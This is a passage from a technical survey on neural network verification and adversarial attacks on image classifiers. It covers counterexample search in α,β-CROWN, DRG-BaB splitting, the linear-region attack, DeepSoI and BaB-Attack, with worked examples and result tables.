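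α,β-CROWN searches for counterexamples in two places. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on control problems, describes a pipeline that first runs PGD from a large batch of starting inputs, then tries a single bound computation, and only then starts branch and bound. During branch and bound it searches again inside each subdomain. The tutorial's reason is that counterexamples may be easier to find in a smaller domain, which is a different advantage from a better starting point. The minimiser of each subdomain's bound would be an obvious place to start such a search, and BaB-Attack, from 2022, does feed such points into its pool of candidates.

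### When the relaxation points the wrong way

Relaxation does well on f and F because the relaxed margin happens to slope towards the violation. That slope depends on the choice of lines as well as on the network. The next table uses the same f and changes only the lower line of the second neuron.

| Lower line for ReLU(x − 0.7) | Linear bound on f | Lowest value of the bound | Real margin there | Where descent ends |
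|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as in CROWN | −0.925 − 1.125x | −2.05, at x = 1 | 1.85 | x = 0.7, a violation |
| about 0.087(x − 0.7) | −1.7125 | −1.7125, at every x | varies | depends on the x chosen |
| 0.15(x − 0.7), as in VeriNet | −2.29 + 0.825x | −3.115, at x = −1 | 0.2 | x = −1, no violation |

VeriNet's relaxation uses a lower line parallel to the upper one, and the relaxation's optimum is the point where ordinary descent gets stuck. An attack started there would begin with all ten inputs of F in the wrong basin.

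The middle row has the tightest bound, equal to that of the linear program, but gives the least information about where to start. The best slope cancels x from the bound, so every input minimises it. If the optimiser stops at a slope slightly below the best one, it selects x = 1, and if slightly above, x = −1. The same cancellation occurs for any pixel that the linear program places strictly inside its range, so tightening the bound can give the attack a worse starting point.

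The full linear program can also be misled. Suppose that f gets two more neurons that compute the same value and cancel:

− 6 ReLU(−x − 0.5) + 6 ReLU(−x − 0.5).

This adds zero at every x, so the margin is unchanged. But the triangle relaxation treats the two neurons as independent, so it can give the first a large output and the second a small one. The possible difference is largest at x = −0.5, where the relaxed margin now reaches its minimum of −2.6125. The real margin there is 0.45, and descent from that point leads to x = −1. If all ten parts of F contain such a pair, descent from the relaxation optimum ends at F = 4.1, the highest of its 1,024 local minima, whereas a random start would have a one in a million chance of leading to a counterexample.

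A trained network is unlikely to contain neurons that cancel exactly, but neurons in the same layer can be strongly correlated, and the triangle relaxation ignores this. Splitting corrects the error gradually. If a solver fixes the negatively weighted neuron of the pair off, the optimum for that input moves back to 0.7, so ten correct decisions, one per input, move the seed for F to the violation. But the seed is not guaranteed to lie in the right basin until the solver has fixed every neuron.

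Experiments are therefore needed to show how often relaxation seeds help on trained networks, and none of these studies isolates that effect. The test would run the same gradient search from relaxation optima and from random points, with equal numbers of starts and steps, and compare the number of counterexamples found. VeriNet's comparison with Neurify comes closest, but it has no random starts.

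### Using the spurious point to choose the next split

A spurious optimum also shows where the relaxation is inaccurate. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses it to decide which neuron to split next. The paper's method, DRG-BaB, was added to α,β-CROWN. It computes the relaxed optimum from the box formula, so it needs neither a linear-program solver nor an extra pass through the network to find that point. DRG-BaB then runs the real network at the point and stops if it finds a violation. If the point is spurious, DRG-BaB scores every unstable neuron instead of starting a descent.

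The score measures the relaxation error at that point instead of the width of the neuron's range. Li and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted neurons, one with inputs from −2 to 18 and the other with inputs from −4 to 4. A rule based on width would split the first. Suppose the first neuron's input is 8 at the spurious point and the second's is 0. The upper line then overstates the first neuron's output by 1 (9 instead of 8) and the second's by 2 (2 instead of 0), so splitting the second neuron removes the larger error.

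If A is the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound and z its input at the spurious point, the score is

|A| · (upper line at z − ReLU(z)) if A < 0, and 0 otherwise.

Neurons with positive coefficients score zero because the bound uses their lower lines, whose slopes α,β-CROWN can already adjust. The upper line is fixed by l and u, so only splitting can improve it.

On f, the score works at the linear program's optimum but not at the corners that the box formula returns. At x = 0.7, the first neuron scores 6.5 × 0.225 = 1.4625, which is the entire difference between the relaxed margin and the real one. At x = 1 and x = −1, its input is at one end of its range, where the upper line is exact, so it scores zero. The second neuron scores zero everywhere because its coefficient is positive. The score fails at the corners partly because f has only one input. With many inputs, a corner of the box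 rarely puts every neuron at an end of its range.

Li and colleagues compared their score with two other splitting rules inside the same verifier. BaBSR, from Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each split would raise the bound. FSB, from De Palma and colleagues, uses scores that are quick to compute to select a few candidates in each layer, then computes the bounds that would result from splitting them. The table gives means per case.

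| Network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, DRG-BaB | Branches, FSB | Seconds, BaBSR | Seconds, DRG-BaB | Seconds, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.80 | 7.07 | 10.27 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.18 | 30.90 | 19.61 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.66 | 29.37 | 26.11 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.53 | 9.64 | 8.40 |

On average, DRG-BaB was clearly faster than BaBSR on the Deep network and moderately faster on Base, but slower on the other two. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and was faster than DRG-BaB on three. A few hard cases largely determine these averages. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR in 93% of cases and had a median of 4 branches, compared with 5 for BaBSR, but a few very large trees raised its average.

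They also computed the same score at the centre of the box to test whether the spurious point itself mattered. On the Wide network, this raised the mean number of branches from 52,884 to 79,847 and the time from 30.9 to 45.1 seconds. On the Deep network, the mean rose only from 8 to 11 branches. The medians were the same in both tests, so the benefit again came from the hard cases. Replacing the coefficient A with the real network's gradient at the spurious point had a much larger effect, raising the mean on the Deep network from 8 branches to 310,939.

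Another test also counted the lower-line errors. This raised the average from 578 branches to 43,855 among the CIFAR-10 Base cases that both versions solved. The result went in the same direction on all three CIFAR-10 networks, but the case-by-case comparison contains an error. Its rows list 61, 49 and 14 cases in which the original score needed fewer branches. These add up to 124, but the table gives the total as 63.

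These experiments support using the spurious point to guide splitting, at least on hard cases, but they don't measure how much it helps find counterexamples, because the tables combine proofs and violations. A rule that shortens proofs may not reach a leaf with a violation any sooner. Other methods use the results of the bound computation to decide which subproblem to visit first. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), for example, uses them to estimate how likely each subproblem is to contain a counterexample.

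## 2018 to 2022: moving between activation patterns by local search

A search over activation patterns can work without a tree of bounds by solving one pattern, moving to a nearby one, and keeping the better result. Two methods did this between 2018 and 2022. The linear-region attack draws random inputs near its best adversarial example and solves the problem exactly in the region around each. DeepSoI flips one neuron at a time in a relaxed problem and measures how far the relaxed solution is from a real run of the network.

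### The linear-region attack

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image x0 that alters its label. They measured the change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Their attack takes an input y and records its activation pattern. As long as that pattern holds, the input of neuron i is a linear function vᵢ·x + cᵢ. Its coefficients come from multiplying the weight matrices together, with the rows of the off neurons set to zero. The region around y then consists of all x with

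vᵢ·x + cᵢ ≥ 0 for every neuron i that is on at y,

vᵢ·x + cᵢ ≤ 0 for every neuron i that is off at y.

The margin is also linear in this region, say w·x + c, so the nearest change of label inside it is the solution of

minimise ‖x − x0‖ subject to w·x + c ≤ 0, the inequalities above, and the limits on pixel values.

This is a convex quadratic program, so a solver can find its exact minimum. The attack solves it once for each wrong label it targets.

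Unlike descent, solving the program requires no step size and gives the same result from any point in a region. For example, take the one-input margin f with original input x0 = 0. In the region around 0, where both neurons are off, the margin 0.7 + 0.5x reaches zero only at x = −1.4, which is outside the box, so the program has no solution. But if the attack draws any y between 0.5 and 0.7, the margin in that region is 3.95 − 6x, and the program returns x = 0.658, the nearest violation.

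The attack still has to decide which region to solve next. The obvious choice is the one across the edge where the last solution lies. Croce and Hein rejected this because the solution usually lies where many edges meet, and the number of regions touching such a point grows roughly exponentially with the number of edges. They drew random points instead:

1. Start from an adversarial example found by DeepFool, a fast gradient attack, and move it back towards the original image until it reaches the decision boundary. Also solve the region that contains the original image.
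2. Keep ten adversarial examples, none more than 1.5 times as far away as the best. Draw ten random points around each and solve their regions. Do this five times, replacing the worst of the ten whenever a better one turns up.
3. Draw ten random points around the best example and solve their regions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice with smaller search radii.

With these settings, the attack solves at most 1,531 regions per image. Because it samples points rather than patterns, it visits large regions more often than small ones. Croce and Hein saw this as an advantage, since a limited number of large regions covers more of the input space. It is a disadvantage when violations lie in narrow regions. In F, the sum of ten copies of f, a point drawn uniformly from the box is no more likely to land in a piece with a violation than gradient descent from a random start is to reach one.

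Other methods choose the next region systematically. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) crosses the edge nearest to the original image, which changes one neuron, and solves the new region. If the best adversarial example found is closer than the next edge, it is provably the nearest one. The method searches at most five neighbouring regions, so it can only settle cases in which the answer is close by. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (2024) solves a linear program in one region, takes a small step past the solution in the same direction, and continues from the region it lands in. Its starting points come from the linear relaxation, like those VeriNet used for gradient descent.

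### Comparison with exact minimums and with Carlini-Wagner

Croce and Hein first tested the linear-region attack on two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden neurons, for which they could compute the true minimum distance with a mixed-integer program. The attack found that minimum for all 50 test images on both networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack's distances were on average 3% above the minimum on one network and 7% on the other, and its worst result on each was about 45% above. The linear-region attack took at most about two seconds per image, compared with more than 1,000 seconds for the mixed-integer program, but the researchers used their own implementation of that program, which may have been slow.

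They then ran the attack on 18 fully connected networks with 1,024 to 10,240 neurons, where no exact minimum was available. On 16 of them, the distances from Carlini-Wagner were on average 1.3% to 9.0% longer. On the other two, both MNIST networks with ten hidden layers, Carlini-Wagner was slightly better on average, but on one of these it found no adversarial example for 61 of 500 images.

Results on individual images can differ greatly from the averages, in both directions. For one traffic-sign image, Carlini-Wagner's example was five times as far away as the linear-region attack's. For one MNIST image, it was only 27% as far away. The local search can therefore end far from the optimum too, and Croce and Hein tested whether more time would help. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, they took the 79 images for which Carlini-Wagner had done clearly better and ran their attack seven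 times, starting each run from the previous result. Carlini-Wagner's distance was on average 87% of theirs after the first run and 93% after the seventh. By then their attack had found closer examples than Carlini-Wagner for 24 images but was still worse on the other 55. Some images still improved considerably in the late runs.

### Scaling the attack to millions of neurons

The first version wrote out the inequalities of each region in full and passed them to Gurobi, which is impossible for a large network. With 2.88 million neurons and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the matrix A of coefficients would have nearly nine billion entries for each region. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, avoided writing out this matrix by solving the dual of the quadratic program with accelerated gradient steps.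 These steps only need the products of A and its transpose with vectors. A product with A takes one forward pass through the linearised network, and a product with the transpose takes a forward and a backward pass. The whole computation then fits on a GPU if the network does.

Each dual value is also a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example in the region, so the solver can abandon a region as soon as the bound exceeds the best distance found so far. Otherwise, it stops after 500 steps with an approximate solution, which may lie slightly outside the region. The attack therefore runs the real network on this solution and, if the label has not changed, moves a little further along the same line. Croce and colleagues estimated that the new solver was about a thousand times faster than the old one.

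They also changed how the attack draws points. To set the step length, the attack now raises a random number between 0 and 1 to the sixth or ninth power and multiplies the result by the current distance. With the sixth power, half of all steps are shorter than 1/64 of the current distance. The directions lean towards the original image. The attack records every pattern it has visited and skips repeats. It now starts from the nearest training images with other labels, instead of relying on DeepFool, and moves each towards the original image until it reaches the decision boundary.

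### How much the established attacks overstated robustness

Croce and colleagues compared the attack with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on 19 networks, using five Euclidean radii for each. On most networks, they gave PGD up to 10,000 random starts and Carlini-Wagner up to 100,000 iterations. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack, so a weak attack makes it look too high.

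The next table compares the linear-region attack's robust accuracy on each network with the lowest that any established attack reached at the same radius. The third column gives the most, in percentage points, by which the established attacks' lowest accuracy exceeded the linear-region attack's at any radius, and the last column gives the most by which it fell below. "Per-pixel" means that the network was trained to resist changes limited separately for each pixel, as in the boxes of the earlier sections. One image accounts for 0.2 points, or one point on the two residual networks.

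| Network | Training | Established attacks too high by | Linear-region attack too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | PGD examples, Euclidean | 0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | PGD examples, per-pixel | 50.4 | 0 |
| MNIST | region-enlarging, per-pixel | 22.2 | 0 |
| MNIST | linear relaxation, per-pixel | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | region-enlarging, Euclidean | 3.2 | 0 |
| MNIST | linear relaxation, Euclidean | 8.8 | 0 |
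| Traffic signs | ordinary | 3.6 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | PGD examples, Euclidean | 0.6 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | PGD examples, per-pixel | 4.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD examples, Euclidean | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD examples, per-pixel | 0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | four networks trained for provable robustness | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | ordinary | 1 | 1 |
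| CIFAR-10, residual | PGD examples, per-pixel | 3 | 1 |

The 50-point gap comes from the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples. At a radius of 2.0, the best established attack reduced the network's robust accuracy to 53.6%, while the linear-region attack reduced it to 3.2%. At a radius of 1.5, the linear-region attack reduced it to 25.8%, compared with 35% when another team took the best result from 11 attacks for each image.

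The three largest gaps occur on MNIST networks trained against per-pixel changes and then tested with Euclidean ones. Most other gaps are a few points. On the three main CIFAR-10 networks, the established attacks usually did as well or better. Croce and colleagues suggest that these networks are so easy to attack that even weaker methods come close to the optimum.

A later gradient attack closed most of the gap, which suggests that the weakness was in PGD and Carlini-Wagner rather than in gradients generally. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, one of the four attacks later combined in AutoAttack. FAB also treats the network as linear around the current point, but it drops the inequalities that bound the linear region, so each step needs only a simple projection instead of a quadratic program. Over 30 combinations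 of network and Euclidean radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB left an average robust accuracy of 35.6%, compared with 37.0% for the linear-region attack, 44.9% for PGD and 45.1% for Carlini-Wagner. Croce and Hein cite gradient masking as one reason PGD does badly on the per-pixel MNIST network. FAB avoids this problem because it uses only the gradient's direction, not its size.

FAB is also much faster. On one CIFAR-10 network, the linear-region attack took 150 hours for 500 images, or 18 minutes per image, while Carlini-Wagner took 55 hours. In a separate test, FAB with 100 restarts took less than three and a half hours for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

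### The sum of infeasibilities

The linear-region attack works only with real inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) instead searches activation patterns using the triangle relaxation. It adds a constraint to the relaxed problem that the margin be zero or negative. A solution to this problem is a counterexample if it is also a real run of the network, so the method searches for such a solution.

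For a neuron with input z and output a, the triangle guarantees that a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. The neuron behaves like a real ReLU exactly when one of these is an equality. Its error is therefore

min(a, a − z),

and the sum of infeasibilities is the total error over all neurons. The total can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when every neuron computes its true output.

A linear program cannot minimise this sum directly because each term contains a "min". But the objective becomes linear if the expression to count for each neuron is fixed in advance, either a for "off" or a − z for "on". A pattern in this method sets only the objective and does not force any neuron to be on or off. The constraints therefore stay the same from one pattern to the next, and the solver can continue from its previous solution. A pattern's objective is never below the true sum of errors, so if its minimum is zero,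 the solution is a counterexample.

The algorithm, DeepSoI, runs as follows:

1. Find any solution of the relaxed problem. If there is none, the property holds. If the solution is a real run of the network, it is a counterexample.
2. Read the on/off pattern from the solution and minimise the corresponding cost. Call the minimum c.
3. Pick a neuron at random, switch its term from a to a − z or back, and minimise again to get c′.
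4. If c′ is no higher than c, accept the flip. Otherwise accept it with probability exp(−10(c′ − c)).
5. Stop when the cost is zero or after two rejected flips.

Step 4 uses the Metropolis acceptance rule, which lets a search escape a local minimum by sometimes accepting a worse state. Without the limit in step 5, the probability that the search had tried every pattern would approach 1 over time, but Wu and colleagues have no guarantee of how long this would take.

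### One flip on a two-neuron network

In the one-input example, z₁ = x − 0.5 and z₂ = x − 0.7, and the relaxed margin is 0.7 + 0.5x − 6.5a₁ + 13a₂. The triangles allow a₁ up to 0.25(x + 1) and a₂ up to 0.15(x + 1). Suppose the solver first returns x = 0 with a₁ = 0.2 and a₂ = 0. At this point, the relaxed margin is −0.6 but the real margin is 0.7, so the solution is spurious. Both z₁ and z₂ are negative at x = 0, so the search starts from the pattern "off, off".

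| Pattern (first, second neuron) | Cost | Minimum | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | a₁ + a₂ | 0.044 | x = −0.822 |
| on, off | a₁ − z₁ + a₂ | 0 | x from 0.658 to 0.7 |
| off, on | a₁ + a₂ − z₂ | 0.2 | x from 0.658 to 0.7 |
| on, on | a₁ − z₁ + a₂ − z₂ | 0 | x from 0.7 to 0.736 |

Minimising the first cost moves x to −0.822, towards the end of the interval where gradient descent gets stuck. If the algorithm then flips the first neuron, the cost becomes a₁ − z₁ + a₂. This is zero when a₁ = x − 0.5 and a₂ = 0, which are the true outputs for x between 0.5 and 0.7. The margin is zero or negative from x = 0.658 onwards, so the algorithm finds the violation after one flip.

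If the algorithm flips the second neuron instead, the minimum rises from 0.044 to 0.2, and it accepts the flip with probability exp(−1.56), or 21%. The pattern "off, on" is impossible in the real network, but the search can pass through it and reach "on, on" with another flip. The solution it finds for "off, on" is already a real violation, but the published algorithm misses it because it only tests whether the cost of the current pattern is zero. Running the network on every solution, as VeriNet does, would catch such cases with very little extra computation.

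For F, the cost of the all-off pattern is 0.911. The cost falls each time the search turns on the first neuron of another input, and it reaches zero after ten such flips. Partial progress towards a violation therefore lowers the cost. Near the end, however, only one of the twenty neurons is the right one to flip, so the search will probably reach two rejections before it picks that neuron.

### DeepSoI inside a complete verifier

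For this reason, Wu and colleagues run DeepSoI at each node of a branch-and-bound tree, in place of the single linear program that an ordinary verifier would solve there. If the local search stops without a result, the verifier splits a neuron and starts a new search in each half. To choose the neuron, it keeps a running average of how much each neuron's flips, including rejected ones, changed the cost, and splits the neuron with the highest average. Near the top of the tree, where there is little data, it uses a fixed rule.

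They tested this on 990 queries over 11 networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, a traffic-sign classifier and a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Each query had a one-hour time limit on a single processor thread. A verifier that solved one linear program per node finished 463 queries. Replacing the linear program with DeepSoI while keeping the same splitting rule raised this to 711, and adding the new splitting rule raised it to 730. A mixed-integer program solved by Gurobi finished 673. It finished more queries than DeepSoI on the smallest MNIST network (77 of 90 against 70) but far fewer on the deepest CIFAR-10 network (30 against 51).

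Most of the verifier's advantage over ERAN, a competing verifier, came from queries that had a counterexample. Wu and colleagues varied the number of rejections allowed on 360 queries. The verifier found 192 counterexamples with a limit of one and 207 with a limit of six. The number of proofs hardly changed, and the average proof took 98 seconds with a limit of one, 84 with three and 188 with six. Wu and colleagues believe that a somewhat longer local search can speed up proofs because the solver reuses the bounds it derives during that search.

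Wu and colleagues built DeepSoI in Marabou, an open-source verifier. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSoI has since replaced Reluplex as the verifier's default procedure at each node. Marabou can also run several copies on the same query with different random seeds, which makes use of the randomness in the flips.

### Improving on AutoAttack's distances

Wu and colleagues also tested whether an attack would have found the same counterexamples. For each of 120 cases (40 images on each of three fully connected MNIST networks), they used binary search to find the smallest per-pixel radius at which AutoAttack succeeded. They then lowered that radius by 2% at a time and searched for another adversarial example with the same wrong label, until their verifier proved that none existed or 30 minutes had passed.

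The verifier found a closer example in 64 of the 120 cases. In these, the radius fell by 26.3% on average and by 58% at most. Over all 120 cases, the average reduction was about 14%. By comparison, Marro and Lombardi's pool of seven attacks overestimated the true distance by 4.1% on MNIST.

Part of the difference may come from the binary search. AutoAttack was designed for a fixed radius, and if it fails at 0.15, the search then tries only larger radii, even if AutoAttack would have succeeded at a smaller one. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the distance directly, and its results in the same experiment were closer to the minimum. The verifier improved on them in 85.2% of cases, but the median reduction in distance was only 6% and the largest 14%. So although AutoAttack missed violations at many of the radii tested, its results probably overstate the gap between the true minimum and the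 nearest example that a good selection of attacks would find.

### What each search measures and where it gets stuck

The linear-region attack always holds a valid adversarial example and tries to reduce its distance from the original input, so the user can stop at any point and keep the result. DeepSoI tries to reduce a total error and usually has no counterexample until that error reaches zero. A lower error also doesn't reliably mean that the search is closer to a counterexample. In the two-neuron example, the solution with an error of 0.044 is far from any violation, while the one with an error of 0.2 is a violation.

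At each step, the linear-region attack solves a quadratic program whose only variables are the pixels. It searches inside a region known to exist because the attack reached it through a real input. DeepSoI's linear program covers the whole subproblem and has variables for every neuron. This lets the solution move anywhere in the box after a single flip, but the program is harder to scale. The largest network in Wu and colleagues' tests had 5,196 ReLUs, compared with 2.88 million neurons for the linear-region attack.

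The linear-region attack gets stuck when the regions with closer examples are too small or too far away for its random points to reach, as probably happened with many of the 55 images above. Nothing in the attack distinguishes this from having found the optimum. DeepSoI gets stuck when every single flip raises its cost function. The Metropolis rule helps only a little here, since it solved 730 queries and a greedy version that moves to a random neighbour when stuck solved 721. DeepSoI escapes when the surrounding tree search fixes a neuron, which changes the problem. BaB-Attack, also from 2022, avoids the limit of one flip at a time by using large neighbourhood search, which can change many neurons at once around a near miss.

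## 2022: how BaB-Attack searches the tree of activation patterns

BaB-Attack searches the branch-and-bound tree from both ends. A beam search on the GPU follows a limited number of branches down from the root, while a local search on the CPU starts from near misses, inputs with a small positive margin, and changes many neurons at once. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for hard instances that other attacks and verifiers leave unresolved. It often takes minutes where a gradient attack takes seconds, so they suggest running faster attacks first.

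### Why a verifier's search stays near the root

A verifier usually splits the subproblem with the lowest bound. Fixing a neuron adds a constraint to the relaxed problem, which can raise its minimum but never lower it. Both new subproblems therefore tend to have higher bounds than their parent, and the lowest remaining bound usually belongs to a subproblem nearer the root. The verifier splits that one next, so it tends to explore many shallow subproblems before it reaches deep ones.

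F, the sum of ten copies of the one-input margin f, shows how long this can take. Its relaxed minimum at the root is −15.025. Suppose the verifier splits the first neuron of each input in turn. Fixing one of these neurons on raises the bound by 1.4625, and fixing it off raises the bound by 1.9125. Worst-bound-first search therefore splits all 15 subproblems in the top four levels before any deeper one. The violation lies in the subproblem where all ten of these neurons are on, whose relaxed minimum equals the true minimum of −0.4. The search splits 632 other subproblems before it selects this one. Always continuing into the half with the lower bound would reach it in ten splits.

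(A verifier that runs the network on each relaxation optimum would find this particular violation at the root. But that shortcut fails once each input also has the cancelling pair of neurons described earlier.)

If the property holds, the detour does no harm, because the verifier has to deal with every subproblem with a negative bound anyway. But if there is a counterexample, most of the 632 splits are wasted. Real networks also have much deeper trees than F. One of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks had an average of 546 unstable neurons per image, and a tree that grows level by level already has over a million subproblems at level 20. The verifier may find a counterexample at any level through a lucky input, but it is certain to find one only at a leaf.

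### Going down eight levels at a time

BaB-Attack's beam search keeps K subproblems at a time and repeats these steps:

1. In each current subproblem, take eight neurons that are not yet fixed and form all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of on and off.
2. Compute a lower bound for every resulting subproblem in one large batch on the GPU, using α,β-CROWN.
3. Discard the subproblems with positive bounds.
4. Sample K of the others without replacement, with higher probabilities for those with lower bounds.
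5. Pass the most promising of these to a MIP solver, and return to step 1 with all K.

In the experiments, the number of levels per round, D, is 8. Zhang and colleagues set K to B/2^D, where B is the largest batch that fits in the GPU's memory. If B is 4,096, for example, K is 16. The first round then computes 256 bounds, and each later round computes at most 4,096. After 13 rounds, the search has fixed 104 neurons in each surviving subproblem and computed at most 49,408 bounds. A tree grown level by level would complete only 14 levels with that many bounds. A round commonly takes a few seconds.

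With B fixed, a larger D moves the search down the tree faster but leaves it fewer alternatives. The search would keep 256 subproblems per round at D = 4 and only one at D = 12. Expanding eight levels at once also skips the bounds at the intermediate levels. Computing those too would take 510 bounds per parent instead of 256, but a positive bound at an intermediate level would sometimes rule out a whole branch early.

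Because the bounds determine which subproblems survive, BaB-Attack uses more computation to tighten them, with α,β-CROWN optimising both the slopes α and the multipliers β for up to 100 steps. Tighter bounds discard more subproblems in step 3 and make the ranking in step 4 less dependent on relaxation error.

### How strongly the bounds steer the sampling

Write LBᵢ for the lower bound of subproblem i. If LBᵢ is negative, the probability of drawing subproblem i first is

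pᵢ = exp(−T · LBᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−T · LBⱼ),

where the sum covers all subproblems with negative bounds. Otherwise pᵢ is zero. Zhang and colleagues set T to 0.1.

For example, four subproblems with bounds of −3, −2, −1 and 0.5 have weights of 1.35, 1.22, 1.11 and 0, so their probabilities are 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 and 0. The first three are almost equally likely to be chosen. The ratio between two nonzero probabilities is exp(0.1 × the difference in bounds), so a difference of 10 makes the subproblem with the lower bound 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 30 makes it 20 times as likely.

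The paper calls T a temperature, but a temperature normally divides the exponent. Dividing by 0.1 would have the opposite effect and give the subproblem with bound −3 a probability of 99.995%. The difference matters in F. If the first round fixes the first neurons of inputs 1 to 8, only the child with all eight neurons on contains the violation.

| First neurons on, out of 8 | Number of children | Lower bound | Probability of each, multiplying by 0.1 | Probability of each, dividing by 0.1 |
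|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | −3.325 | 0.47% | 92% |
| 7 | 8 | −2.875 | 0.45% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 70 | −1.525 | 0.39% | practically 0 |
| 1 | 8 | −0.175 | 0.34% | practically 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.275 | 0 | 0 |

With the published formula and K = 16, the child with the violation survives the round about 7% of the time, compared with 6% if the bounds were used only to rule out the last row. Dividing by 0.1 would make the child almost certain to survive.

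But steep weights do better here only because the child with the lowest bound happens to contain the violation. If each input instead has the cancelling pair of neurons for which the triangle relaxation is misleading, the half with the first neuron off has a relaxed minimum of −1.55 and the half with it on has −0.25 (recomputing l and u for each half). The child with the violation then has the highest bound of all 256. It still survives about 4% of the time under the published formula, but almost never if T divides. Flat weights therefore give some protection against misleading bounds, but they make little use of good ones.

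Because these weights are nearly equal, the bounds guide the search mainly by ruling out subproblems. They rule out one child of 256 in the first round of F, and more as the search goes deeper and the bounds rise. The bounds helped in practice, since guided beam search found more counterexamples than random top-down search on both MNIST networks where the researchers compared the two.

### Solving promising subproblems exactly

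Before the beam reaches the leaves, BaB-Attack passes promising subproblems to a general-purpose MIP solver as sub-MIPs. The neurons fixed by the beam search keep their states, and the solver chooses the rest. Each fixed neuron removes one binary variable. The sub-MIPs also use bounds l and u computed with α-CROWN, which are much tighter than those in the original implementation by Tjeng and colleagues.

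Every solution of a sub-MIP is a real run of the network, so a solution with a negative margin is a successful attack. If time runs out before the solver finds one, the best input so far may still be close enough to a counterexample to be useful.

Each sub-MIP had a time limit of 30 seconds on the smaller MNIST network, 180 on the larger one and 360 on the CIFAR-10 networks. The computer ran up to eight at once, and the whole attack could take up to an hour. If every sub-MIP used its full time, an hour would allow 960 on the smaller MNIST network but only 80 on a CIFAR-10 network. With so few attempts, the attack depends heavily on which subproblems it chooses and how many neurons it can safely fix beforehand, and the pool of near misses is meant to help with both.

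### The pool of near misses

The pool holds up to M inputs from the allowed region. The attack fills it using a version of PGD that is designed to produce varied results. As the search continues, it adds:

- the inputs behind the upper bounds that α,β-CROWN finds for each subproblem, which come from PGD started at dual solutions
- the solutions of the sub-MIPs from the beam search
- the solutions of the sub-MIPs from the local search

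Whenever there are more than M candidates, the attack keeps those with the smallest margins. Their activation patterns must all be different. Otherwise, a single deep local minimum could fill the pool with inputs that have the same activation pattern only because they are nearly identical.

The attack runs each near miss through the network and records which neurons are on. Diving then fixes neurons whose state is the same across the near misses, while the local search frees neurons whose state differs.

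### Diving: fixing what the near misses have in common

In integer programming, diving means fixing many variables at once by a rule of thumb to get deep into the tree quickly. A general-purpose solver takes its rule from the solutions it has found itself. BaB-Attack takes it from the pool. If neuron i is on in nᵢ of the M near misses, its agreement is

c(i) = |nᵢ − M/2| / M + 0.5.

The value c(i) is the share of the pool in which neuron i is in its majority state, so it runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for complete agreement. If the neuron is on in nine members of a pool of ten, c(i) = |9 − 5|/10 + 0.5 = 0.9. If c(i) is at least a threshold C, the attack fixes the neuron in its majority state. It adds these constraints to the sub-MIPs along with those from the beam search, but only for neurons that the beam search has left free, because fixing a neuron both on and off would make the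 problem unsolvable.

Diving can find a pattern that no near miss has. Suppose the pool for F contains ten inputs, each with a margin of 0.05. Each input has nine coordinates at 0.7 and one at −1, and the coordinate at −1 is different in each input. The first neuron of each coordinate is on in nine of the ten inputs, so diving with a threshold of 0.9 fixes all ten first neurons on. However diving fixes the second neurons, the remaining problem contains the point with every coordinate at 0.7, where the margin is −0.4, so the solver finds the violation.

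This pool is unrealistically good, because only about one random descent in 35,000 ends with exactly nine coordinates right. The ten best results of 500 descents would usually have six or seven right. Agreement on most of these neurons would be well below 0.9, so diving would fix few of them.

A low threshold can also produce an impossible pattern. Suppose that at most two of three neurons can be on together, and that the pool has three near misses, each with a different pair on. Each neuron is on in two of the three, so a threshold of 0.6 fixes all three neurons on, which no input can satisfy. With C = 1, the pool's members satisfy all the diving constraints, so only the additional constraints from the beam can leave the sub-MIP without a solution.

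### An earlier relative: fixing neurons by their usual state on data

*Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) had already used the idea of fixing neurons by statistics, in work on detecting tampered networks. An owner who runs a network on a cloud service may want to know whether someone has altered its weights. To check, the owner needs an input, called a sensitive sample, on which the altered network would give a noticeably different output. Docena, Wahl and colleagues modelled a typical alteration and used Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, to search for such an input. The solver was slow because there are many possible combinations of ReLU states.

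Their remedy begins by running the training data through the network and counting how often each neuron is on. A neuron's decision bias is the share of inputs on which it is in its more common state. In a toy network with 1,000 training inputs, for instance, one neuron was on for 377 and off for 623, so its bias was 62% towards off. Another was on for all 1,000. The algorithm then works as follows:

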